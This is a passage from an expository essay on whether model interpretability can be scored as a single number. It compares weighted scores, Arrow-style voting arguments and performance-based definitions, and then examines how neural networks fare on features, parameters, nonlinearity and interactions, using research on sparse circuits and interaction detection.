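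Part of this advantage arises because they counted a feature's effect as monotone only if the training procedure forced it to be. Forests, Explainable Boosting Machines and ordinary boosted trees impose no such constraint, so every feature these models used counted as non-monotone, even if its effect rose steadily.

To compare whole sets of models, the researchers did use a single number, called the hypervolume. For one model, it comes to

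AUC × (1 − NF) × (1 − NI) × (1 − NNM)

and for a set it is the volume that the models cover together. A model that uses every feature gets zero, however accurate it is. Explainable Boosting Machines always use every feature, so they added nothing to the total for the standard methods. A different choice of the worst possible value for each measure would have given them some credit.

In *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) explain the case for reporting a set of alternatives. Developers can always combine several goals into one number, but they often don't know how to weight the goals until they have seen the alternatives. Someone who learns that seven extra features reduce the error by only 0.01, as in the last two rows of the wine table, can make a better decision than someone who had to decide in advance how much error reduction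 justifies an extra feature. Karl and colleagues also point out that a penalized error, like the one in LASSO, is already a weighted sum of two goals. Generalized cross-validation also fixes a trade-off in advance, through its penalty for knots.

With a set, someone still has to choose a model, which is a fair amount of work when there are 27.

### Proposals for a single number

Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, start from Miller's claim that people can handle about seven chunks of information. Their score is

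E = w₁/Nᵢ + w₂/Nₒ + w₃(1 − I)

where Nᵢ is the number of chunks that go into the model, Nₒ is the number in the explanation, I is the interaction strength between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. By default, each weight is one third. They applied it to models that predict mortgage bankruptcies:

| | All features | Features chosen with expert knowledge | Features merged into five concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
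| Input chunks | 30 | 7 | 7 |
| Output chunks | 30 | 7 | 5 |
| Interaction strength | 0.556 | 0.5233 | 0.5251 |
| Score | 0.1701 | 0.2539 | 0.2723 |

Islam and colleagues report that the merged features improve explainability by 60%. But no experiment links their score to anyone's understanding, so the percentage has no clear meaning. The example doesn't test the weights either, because the model with all features is worse on each of the three terms and would come last whatever the weights.

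The formula ranks more varied models poorly. Because it divides by the number of chunks, going from one input to two lowers the score far more than going from 30 to 300. A linear model with 300 features, all shown in the explanation, scores (1/300 + 1/300 + 1)/3 = 0.336. The stairway lamp with two switches scores (1/2 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 0.333. The formula therefore rates the 300-term sum as slightly easier to explain than the lamp, even though children understand the lamp. It also has no term for the shape of curves.

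Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, avoid weights by using only one dimension, model size. Ordinary counts of size don't allow comparisons between decision trees and other kinds of model, so they define "decision complexity" as the smallest number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction. A tree's complexity is its number of nodes, and a random forest's is the total over its trees. A linear model's is its number of features plus one for the intercept, a neural network's is its number of connections, and a nearest-neighbour model's is its number of training examples.

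Jo and colleagues used the measure to compare the accuracy of simple and complex models, and found that the best complex models were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than their small trees. The measure is probably good enough for contrasts as large as that between a tree and a forest. But the counts don't quite match the definition. A balanced tree with 63 nodes has a complexity of 63, even though one prediction takes only five questions and a leaf. A nearest-neighbour model trained on 5,000 sales has a complexity of 5,000 whether each sale has two features or 200. Curves and interactions increase the complexity only if they add parameters.

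Marco Virgolin and co-authors took a more promising route in 2020, when they estimated the weights from people's answers. In an online survey, people worked out the values of mathematical formulas and judged how the output would behave as a variable changed. The researchers then fitted a linear model to the results:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × (symbols) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5 × (such operations nested in one another)

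Non-arithmetic operations include sines and logarithms. Adding a logarithm lowers the score by 0.2 + 0.5 + 3.4 = 4.1 points, while adding one more variable with a plus sign lowers it by 0.9. So by this estimate, one logarithm adds about as much difficulty as four or five extra additions, an exchange rate that the other proposals don't provide.

The scoring formula holds only for formulas like those in the survey. Each feature in a linear model adds four symbols and two operations, which lower the score by 1.8 points. The score therefore falls below zero at 44 features, although people can't give fewer than zero correct answers. The scoring formula also lowers the score by the same amount for floor area × distance as for 3 × floor area, so it doesn't account separately for interactions. It can't score a tree, because trees consist of comparisons.

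### Three models with three winners

A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a developer has three models of apartment prices that are equally accurate.

The first is a linear model with 30 features and 31 parameters. The second is a tree with nine nodes. It first splits apartments at 70 m², and splits the larger ones again at 120 m². It splits the smaller ones by whether they are near the centre, then splits the central ones by the building's age. The tree has four cut-offs and five prices, one parameter per node. The third is an additive model with four features. Each of its curves has five straight pieces that join at fixed places, so it needs 20 slopes and a constant.

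| | Linear model | Tree | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 30 | 3 | 4 |
| Parameters | 31 | 9 | 21 |
| Most pieces in one feature's effect | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Highest interaction order | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Each model does worse than each of the others on at least one dimension. The linear model has the simplest one-variable effects but the most features and parameters. The tree does better than the additive model on every dimension except interaction order.

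We can combine the dimensions into one score by dividing each number by the largest in its row, multiplying the result by a weight and adding up the products. A lower score means a simpler model.

| Weights for features, parameters, pieces and order | Linear model | Tree | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

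The second set of weights reverses the first set's ranking, and the third puts the additive model first. All three sets are defensible. The first suits someone who has to calculate predictions by hand, since every feature and parameter adds work. The second suits someone who wants to know what a change in one feature does, because in a linear model that depends on only one coefficient, however many features there are. The third suits someone who wants to look at graphs. The additive model needs four graphs and the linear model needs 30, while the tree's three-way interaction doesn't fit on a single flat graph.

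Dividing by the largest number causes another problem. Suppose the developer adds a fourth candidate, a tree with 30 questions about 30 different features, 61 nodes and interactions up to order ten. With the second set of weights, the small tree's score drops from 0.68 to 0.38 and the additive model's from 0.61 to 0.49. The small tree now ranks above the additive model, although neither has changed. The large tree raises the highest interaction order, so the difference between order one and order three counts for less. We could divide by fixed numbers instead, but choosing them is another way of choosing weights.

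### Does a single degree exist?

Räz thinks that trade-offs between the dimensions make it hard, and perhaps impossible, to obtain a single degree of interpretability. His examples are small trees, which people can follow despite their high-order interactions, and the choice between MARS and additive models.

These examples show that no single dimension can serve as the score, but they don't rule out combining the dimensions. Mathematically, a consistent score is easy to construct, because any weighted sum with positive weights ranks every pair of models and never contradicts dominance. But there are infinitely many such sums, and we have no clear basis for choosing one. Apartment prices also combine several competing qualities, but there buyers' choices determine how much a square metre of floor area is worth compared with a kilometre of distance. Nothing comparable tells us how to weigh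 a feature against an interaction.

Experiments could measure such exchange rates. In the alien experiments, an extra cognitive chunk slowed people down about as much as five or six extra lines. But the rates probably depend on the task, since extra features in a linear model make its predictions harder to guess but don't make the effects of changes harder to guess. We can therefore expect at most one set of weights for each task and group of readers. In complexity theory, the ranking of trees and linear models for computers also depends on the query.

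A weighted sum also assumes that the dimensions don't interact, so that increasing one makes a model harder to interpret by the same amount whatever the values of the others. This is doubtful, because extra curvature probably adds more difficulty when there are many features. One bar chart can show the slopes of 30 straight lines, but 30 irregular curves need 30 graphs.

A model's values on these dimensions can also depend on how we write it down. For example, the mortgage rule is shorter than the lamp's rule as a tree but longer as a sum of products. Any score that includes model size therefore needs a rule for which form to measure, and the choice of weights can't provide one.

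Räz gives good reason to doubt that a single score could hold across all tasks, groups of readers and ways of writing models. But once those three are fixed, a single score may well exist, and researchers could estimate it.

Even without agreed weights, one model is clearly simpler than another if it scores better under every reasonable set of weights. This can be true even when neither dominates. In the example with three models, if features, parameters and pieces get equal weights, the tree scores better than the additive model as long as interaction order gets less than about 29% of the total weight. Two people who disagree about how much weight to give interaction order may still agree that the tree is simpler if both give it less than that.

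### Lessons from voting

Philosophers have studied the same problem for scientific theories. Thomas Kuhn listed five virtues of a good theory (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness) and denied that any algorithm could combine them. In 2011, Samir Okasha supported Kuhn's claim by treating each virtue as a voter who ranks the theories and applying a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved around 1950.

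Arrow's theorem applies to three or more options and at least two voters. It concerns rules that turn the voters' rankings into an overall ranking, and it asks such a rule to meet four conditions:

- It works for every combination of rankings.
- If every voter prefers A to B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter always gets their way.

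Arrow proved that no rule meets all four.

The three apartment models illustrate the difficulty when the four dimensions are treated as voters. Under majority rule, the tree beats the additive model by three dimensions to one, and the additive model beats the linear model by two to one, with a tie on interaction order. A consistent ranking would then place the tree above the linear model, but those two draw two to two. The score with the rescaled rows avoids this inconsistency but breaks the third condition, because adding a fourth model reversed the order of two others.

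The theorem assumes that voters only rank the options. Okasha pointed to a solution that Amartya Sen had found for welfare economics, which is to use more information than rankings. If we know how much better one option is than another on each dimension, and can compare these amounts across dimensions, we can use weighted sums, which meet all the theorem's other conditions. The dimensions of interpretability are counts. A model with 30 features has ten times as many as a model with three, but we can't infer from this how much harder it is to interpret. Going from one feature to two may add more difficulty than going from 29 to 30, or less. Without experiments, we can use the counts for little more than ranking models by difficulty.

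Brian Hedden and Jacob Nebel have examined concepts for which some dimensions give amounts and others only rankings. Interpretability could easily be such a concept. Researchers have estimated how many seconds an extra line adds, but for different kinds of interaction we may only know which is harder. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya shows that several plausible conditions for combining such mixed scales contradict one another. Hedden and Nebel reply that these conditions assume too narrow a view of what measurement permits, and that a more flexible view leaves many ways to combine the dimensions. If they are right, mixed scales don't rule out an overall degree of interpretability, although we would still have to choose how to compute it.

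### Thresholds without a total

A regulator may want a yes/no answer about whether a model is interpretable. A general threshold requires both a single degree of interpretability and a principled reason for where to set the threshold. Räz therefore concludes that necessary and sufficient conditions for interpretability are even harder to find than a degree.

Setting a separate limit for each dimension avoids the need for a single score. Karl and colleagues describe this option for machine learning in general, where developers can treat a requirement as either a goal or a limit. For example, a regulator might accept only models with at most ten features and no interactions beyond order two. Of the three models above, only the additive one would pass. Such a rule is easy to check and doesn't require weighting the dimensions against each other.

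But the rule doesn't let strength on one dimension make up for weakness on another. It would reject the nine-node tree because of one three-way interaction, and it would also reject the bank's mortgage rule, which people can follow easily. It would accept an additive model with ten curves of 50 pieces each unless the regulator also limited the curves. The limits are still arbitrary, like a cut-off for "small" trees.

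### Doubts about the concept

Some writers distrust the concept of interpretability because it has no common measure. Lipton called it ill-defined and denied that it is "monolithic". The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that it lacks a clear meaning and is not an important problem in its own right. On her view, people want interpretable models for other purposes, such as avoiding discrimination, and can often achieve them by other means. For example, an auditor can compare a model's error rates for men and women without understanding how the model works.

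Räz agrees that interpretability isn't uniform but calls this variety benign. He compares it with mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods but it is comparatively easy to check whether a given proof is acceptable. Similarly, people understand a tree through its partition and an additive model through its curves, and in each case we can say clearly what they understand.

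The comparison is a better reply to Lipton than to Krishnan. A concept can be clear in each application without having a single scale, so variety doesn't make interpretability ill-defined. But Krishnan's claim about other means doesn't depend on whether people agree on a definition. To answer it, Räz has to rely on his separate argument that people need to know what a model predicts before they can challenge it. An audit of error rates doesn't give a rejected loan applicant this knowledge.

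If the comparison with proof holds, one standard of success should also apply to all the different ways of understanding a model, although Räz doesn't draw this conclusion. Proofs use many methods, but we judge them all by whether the conclusion follows. For interpretability, an obvious candidate is whether a person can predict what the model will do.

### Scoring the reader

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability by such a standard. They call a model m interpretable for a user if

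τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

where h is the user's own reasoning and τ translates the model's terms into the user's. Suppose a model predicts €195,000 for an apartment of 60 m² that lies 5 km from the centre. We can translate this output into the words "under €200,000". Alternatively, we can describe the apartment to a buyer and let her work out whether the model's price is under €200,000. The model is fully interpretable for her if both routes lead to the same answer for every apartment. If they agree for only some apartments, it is partially interpretable.

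This definition suggests a single score, the share of inputs on which the user's answer matches the model's output. The score needs no weights for features or interactions, because anything that makes a model hard to follow should lower it. It applies to both trees and formulas. It also depends on the user, so the same model can score higher for a doctor than for her patient.

The share can be measured exactly only for the smallest models, because larger ones have too many possible inputs. Barbiero and colleagues therefore propose describing inputs by a much smaller set of concepts that preserve the relevant information, and checking agreement on those. In practice, experimenters test a sample of inputs. One such score is the average error people made when guessing the New York models' predictions.

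A sample can mislead, because people may agree with a model without understanding it. Anyone who can read will agree with a good digit classifier on almost every ordinary handwritten digit, because both are right. On images of random dots, which have no right answer, that person would have no idea what the classifier will output. The score depends heavily on which inputs the experimenter includes, much as interaction strength depends on who applies for a mortgage.

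A single score also requires deciding how much each task counts. In Abdul and colleagues' study of house prices, people with the full additive model remembered it worst but made the smallest errors when predicting the effects of changes. The model's score therefore depends on how much weight memory gets relative to predicting changes. Tasks are easier to weight than features and interactions, because a hospital or a bank usually knows what its staff must do with a model, but the score will still differ from one purpose to another.

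Performance scores can't replace the four dimensions, because a developer needs to know what to change before anyone has tested the model. The two approaches can be combined by treating performance as the standard and using the dimensions to predict it, as in Virgolin's survey. Researchers have so far done this only for narrow families of models, such as short formulas or trees of similar form.

Complexity also matters in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), which describes a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time or computing power. Under its theory, an interpretable model must use concepts in the same sense as the user, base its output only on those concepts, and combine them only in ways the user can work through. Barbiero and colleagues say of a rule with a thousand conditions that "no human can meaningfully process it". Yet a person could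 check a mortgage rule with a thousand conditions one at a time and stop at the first failure, which she couldn't do with an arbitrary table of a thousand yes/no features. The limit therefore depends on the form of the rule as well as its length, and under this theory whoever describes the user must specify which forms she can handle.

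## Where do neural networks fall on the four dimensions?

Räz places deep neural networks at the low-interpretability end of all four dimensions. They usually take high-dimensional inputs such as images, have many free parameters, are highly nonlinear and capture high-order interactions. He calls their ability to predict so well despite these properties one of the main open puzzles about them.

Räz's verdict concerns the predictor functions of networks as people typically use them. The form alone doesn't make a network hard to follow. In Slack and colleagues' experiment, people with a worksheet could calculate the output of tiny networks. Recent research gives little reason to doubt Räz about the whole function of a large network, but it shows that the total number of parameters can be a poor guide, and that a network's parts can be much simpler than the function they compute together.

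### Inputs and curves

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common format for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers. A developer can't drop most of them the way LASSO drops weak features, because the object to be classified may appear anywhere in the picture. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model that processes 256 tokens at a time has far fewer inputs than an image classifier, but each input can take thousands of values.

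Räz's claim about nonlinearity is harder to test, because a network has no shape functions. The effect of brightening one pixel depends on the other pixels, so the curve for that pixel differs from image to image. The claim hardly makes sense for text, because tokens have no natural order, so the effects of putting different tokens in one position don't form a curve whose straightness could be measured.

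Deep networks also differ in how irregular their functions are, so they don't all fall in the same place on this dimension. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) cite earlier studies of image classifiers. These studies found that the slopes of the output with respect to the pixels are often noisy and impossible to interpret in ordinary classifiers, but that people can often make sense of them in classifiers that withstand small changes to the image.

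### Which parameters to count

Earlier studies found little connection between a network's size and how easy its parts are to understand. In 2023, Roland Zimmermann and co-authors tested how well people could tell what single units in image classifiers respond to, and people did no better with larger classifiers than with smaller ones. Removing weights from image classifiers also didn't seem to make their units easier to interpret, according to two studies cited in *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026).

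Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI got a different result in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by making networks sparse during training. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next token in Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. This left each neuron connected to only a few others.

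To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it, which they call a circuit. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons, and edges, the non-zero weights that connect them. An algorithm learned which nodes could be frozen at their average values without raising the error above a set limit. The researchers then counted the remaining edges and averaged the counts over the tasks.

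The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" networks that predicted code about equally well. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. A later attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, copies the type of mark to the place where the quoted text ends. Freezing only the circuits' nodes severely reduced performance.

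They also made networks wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same. Predictions improved and circuits shrank, so the networks with more total parameters were easier to interpret. The number of non-zero weights can't explain the improvement because it didn't change, but each neuron had fewer connections.

Description length rises only a little in this case. Listing the position of one non-zero weight among N parameters takes log₂N bits, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about 3.3 more bits for each non-zero weight. The result favours counting the edges needed for a particular task. But the researchers also used this count to measure interpretability, so the experiment compares one kind of size with another. They concede that circuit size is only a proxy for understanding. To check this proxy, they worked out by hand how three circuits function, which took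 about a day for each. They had chosen these circuits because they looked simple.

Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping sparse networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and don't expect them to match the most capable models.

### Are small circuits real?

A small circuit is of little use if the full network works differently. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and some of them did on the third. Drori then pruned a network for a nonsense task, in which "is" had to follow a male name and "when" a female one. The network had no reason to learn this, but pruning still produced a circuit of about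 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

In another test, the network had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned it on sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can succeed on these by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender, and many of the circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full network was right on 81% of these same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied on this shortcut. Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Drori also replaced the values of removed nodes with zero instead of their averages, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits.

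Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights rather than circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model describe those places in a short piece of code. They counted a weight as interpretable only if its description also held on new text. This was true of 15% and 9.6% of the sampled non-zero weights in two sparse models, but only 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparse training helps, although most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no short description. Even a successful description covers only when a weight matters, and understanding the weight also requires knowing what it contributes.

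Whether one circuit is smaller than another can depend on whether size is measured in weights or nodes. Zhang pruned an image classifier after training and looked for the nodes it needs to recognize one class of object, such as alligators. Removing 70% or 90% of the classifier's weights left circuits with about 3 or 9 times fewer weights, but slightly more nodes. Even before pruning, an average circuit had about 11,000 nodes. Zhang counts nodes because they are what a reader has to interpret, and pruning didn't reduce their number. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, whose networks could adapt to the missing weights from early in training.

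The part of a network that is sufficient for a prediction can also be smaller than the part that contributes to it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) examined 16 story prompts and selected 20 neurons for each. For 14 of the prompts, these neurons alone gave the next word at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. Switching them off cut the word's probability to a median of 12% of its former value. For some prompts, however, much of the probability remained because other neurons supported the same word, and studying only the selected 20 would not reveal them.

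### Interactions within one text

A text of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples, so a computer can't test every group for an interaction. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) describes a method for finding the few interactions that matter. The method treats each word of a text as a feature that is either present or masked, and collects the language model's outputs for many masked versions of the text.

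Suppose that a model rates how favourable the sentence "The flat is not good" is, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| | "good" present | "good" masked |
|---|---|---|
| "not" present | −1 | 0 |
| "not" masked | +1 | 0 |

If z is 1 for a word that is present and −1 for one that is masked, the rating is

f = −0.5 × z(not) − 0.5 × z(not) × z(good)

This is a functional decomposition, like those for the mortgage and the lamp. When the features are yes/no, it is also called a Boolean Fourier transform, which is the mathematical tool SPEX uses. The word "good" has no term of its own because it lowers the rating after "not" by as much as it raises the rating otherwise. A method that scored only single words by their average effect would therefore miss the effect of "good".

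A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible terms, but a computer can find a few large ones without calculating the rest. If only one term matters, the computer records the output for the full text and then masks one word at a time. The output changes sign only if the masked word belongs to the term, so 1,001 outputs are enough to identify a term among 1,000 words, whatever its order. If several terms matter, a sparse Fourier transform chooses masks that sort the terms into groups. It solves the groups that contain a single term, subtracts those terms and continues with what is left. The 2014 algorithm on which SPEX is based failed on every problem that Kang and co-authors tried, so they had to modify it heavily.

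*ProxySPEX* (2025), which presents a faster successor to SPEX from the same group, reports that SPEX can handle about 1,000 features, while an earlier framework for scoring interactions stopped at about 20. SPEX and ProxySPEX both depend on sparsity, meaning that a small number of terms account for most of the output. The paper cites separate evidence that transformers behave this way. ProxySPEX also relies on a hierarchy among the terms. When several words interact, smaller groups of the same words usually matter too. The method therefore fits boosted trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees, which takes far fewer outputs than SPEX needs. This shortcut would fail on the lamp with five switches, as the search in MARS does.

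Sparsity and hierarchy together imply low order. Sparsity alone doesn't, since the lamp has a single varying term of order five. Under hierarchy, a term of order k requires a term for every smaller group of its inputs, so the function has at least 2ᵏ − 1 terms. A function with 200 terms could then have interactions of order seven at most, because order eight requires at least 255 terms. Real language models only tend to follow the hierarchy, so for them this limit is a rough guide.

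None of this conflicts with Räz's conclusion, because these terms describe how the output changes as words are masked in one text, and a different text has its own decomposition. Masking also turns each word into a yes/no feature, which can't have a curved effect, so all the nonlinearity in the decomposition appears as interactions.

### What one explanation reveals about the rest

Local explanations would still help with functional interpretability if a person could infer the whole function from a few of them. Günther and colleagues examined when one explanation narrows down what the function could be. They assume that the reader already knows the function belongs to some class, such as all decision trees of depth three, and then sees the prediction for one input, followed by an explanation of that prediction. The explanation is informative if the functions that fit both the prediction and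 the explanation form a less complex class than those that fit the prediction alone.

They measure the complexity of a class F by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well its functions can match random labels:

R(F) = average of the largest value of (1/n) × Σ σᵢf(xᵢ) over all f in F

Here x₁ to xₙ are random inputs, and each label σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The inputs are numerical features like those in a table, and the functions generally have bounded outputs.

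For linear models, the slopes at one apartment are informative because they permit local-to-global inference. Now suppose that the reader knows only that the function stays within €10 of some linear model. One such function is

price = 3,000 × area + 10 × sin(1,000 × area)

The function's graph looks like a straight line, but its slope varies between −7,000 and 13,000, so the slope at a single apartment reveals almost nothing about the rest of the function. The proof uses the same idea. It takes the function in the class that best matches the random labels and bends it in a tiny region around the explained input until it has the required slope there. The function's values at the other inputs stay the same, so it matches the labels as well as before, and the class is no less complex.

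Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other common explanations:

| Explanation | Not informative if the function could be | Informative if the function is |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes at the input | any differentiable function | limited in slope and curvature |
| Counterfactual, an input with a different outcome | any differentiable function | limited in how fast it changes |
| Shapley values | any decision tree | a shallow tree |
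| Anchor, a simple rule that covers the input | any decision tree | a shallow tree |

The title of Günther and colleagues' paper is a stronger claim than these results establish. They describe their work as a first version of an informal conjecture, and their proofs cover only particular kinds of explanation. Whether an explanation is informative also depends on what the reader already knows. A developer could therefore make explanations of a network more useful by showing that its output changes slowly, or by giving explanations that hold for a whole region of inputs.

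An explanation can also be useful without being informative in this sense, for example to someone contesting a single refused loan. The result is a greater problem for regulators, who have to judge the whole function. They can't avoid it by asking for exact answers, because many questions about a network's predictions are intractable in the worst case.

### The same questions about internal parts

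So far, we have used the four dimensions to describe the function a network computes. Mechanistic interpretability, which includes the work on circuits, studies how the network computes that function. We can apply the same dimensions to each internal part by asking how many inputs it has, how much it takes to describe it, how nonlinear its response is, and how many of its inputs act jointly.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a measure for models that we divide into parts. Their representation complexity is

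description length of the wiring + Σ description length of each kind of part

Suppose the lamp now has ten switches. As a single part, it is a table with 1,024 rows and one bit per row, or 1,024 bits. We can also build it from nine copies of the rule for two switches, each of which combines the result so far with one more switch. The rule has four rows and needs only 4 bits, because we describe it once for all nine copies. To describe the wiring, we give each of the ten switches and eight intermediate results a five-bit label. Each copy needs two labels, so the wiring takes 90 bits and the total is 94. With five switches, the same method saves only 4 bits, taking 28 instead of 32.

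| | Whole lamp | Each part |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 10 | 2 |
| Rows in the table | 1,024 | 4 |
| Interaction order | 10 | 2 |

The parts can therefore be simple on every dimension even when the function isn't. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently splits into a manageable number of parts with a few inputs each. Low interaction order inside a network is thus easy to achieve, and it helps little if there are too many connections between the parts to follow. A computer chip, for example, consists of gates that mostly have one or two inputs, but nobody understands a spreadsheet program by reading the chip's gates.

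The parts must also mean something to the reader. Gauderis and colleagues account for this with a second measure, interpretation complexity, which depends on the person. Splitting a model into parts improves the explanation only if representation complexity falls by at least as much as interpretation complexity rises. They prove that shorter descriptions are always better explanations if the code gives shorter descriptions to models that people find easier to interpret. Satisfying that assumption is most of the difficulty, because someone first has to find out what people find easy to interpret, and the paper reports no experiments on this.

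Internal parts of real networks vary on all four dimensions. A neuron in a dense transformer with 2,048 channels reads from all of them, while a neuron in Gao and colleagues' sparse models reads from only a few. Some parts respond almost like switches, but others carry information in the strength of their signal, so a reader has to learn how the output changes with the input. Attention heads multiply signals, which creates interactions. In the circuit for quotation marks, for example, the type of mark affects the output only to the extent that the head attends to that mark.

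The answers also depend on what we count as a part. Many researchers had considered single neurons too entangled to interpret, so they used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite a model's internal signals as combinations of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the computation can be described just as sparsely using the neurons in one type of layer. If that holds widely, dense networks may be easier to decompose than researchers had assumed.

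A simple set of parts can also misrepresent how the network works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied a tool that replaces parts of a network with more readable ones. In a toy model whose workings the researchers knew, the tool could replace a computation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step computations that still gave matching outputs. The simpler version might suit someone who only wants to understand the function, but it would mislead anyone trying to find out how the network produces its outputs.

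### From parts back to the function

Räz considers inner workings only where they help a person understand the function, and one of Gao and colleagues' circuits did so. It decides whether a list in Python code should end with one closing bracket or two. The network averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and a later attention head checks whether this average is high enough for a list inside another list. Since adding items to the list lowers the average, the researchers predicted that the network would fail on long nested lists. Both this network and dense networks of similar ability failed on them.

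They also predicted that unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment would raise the average, and used such brackets to make the network close a simple list with two brackets. In both cases they could work out from the circuit how a change in the input would change the output, which is one of Räz's criteria for grasping a function. But this understanding covers one narrow task, and they knew in advance which task to look for. About 1,500 edges connect the circuit's channels and some neighbouring parts to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task.
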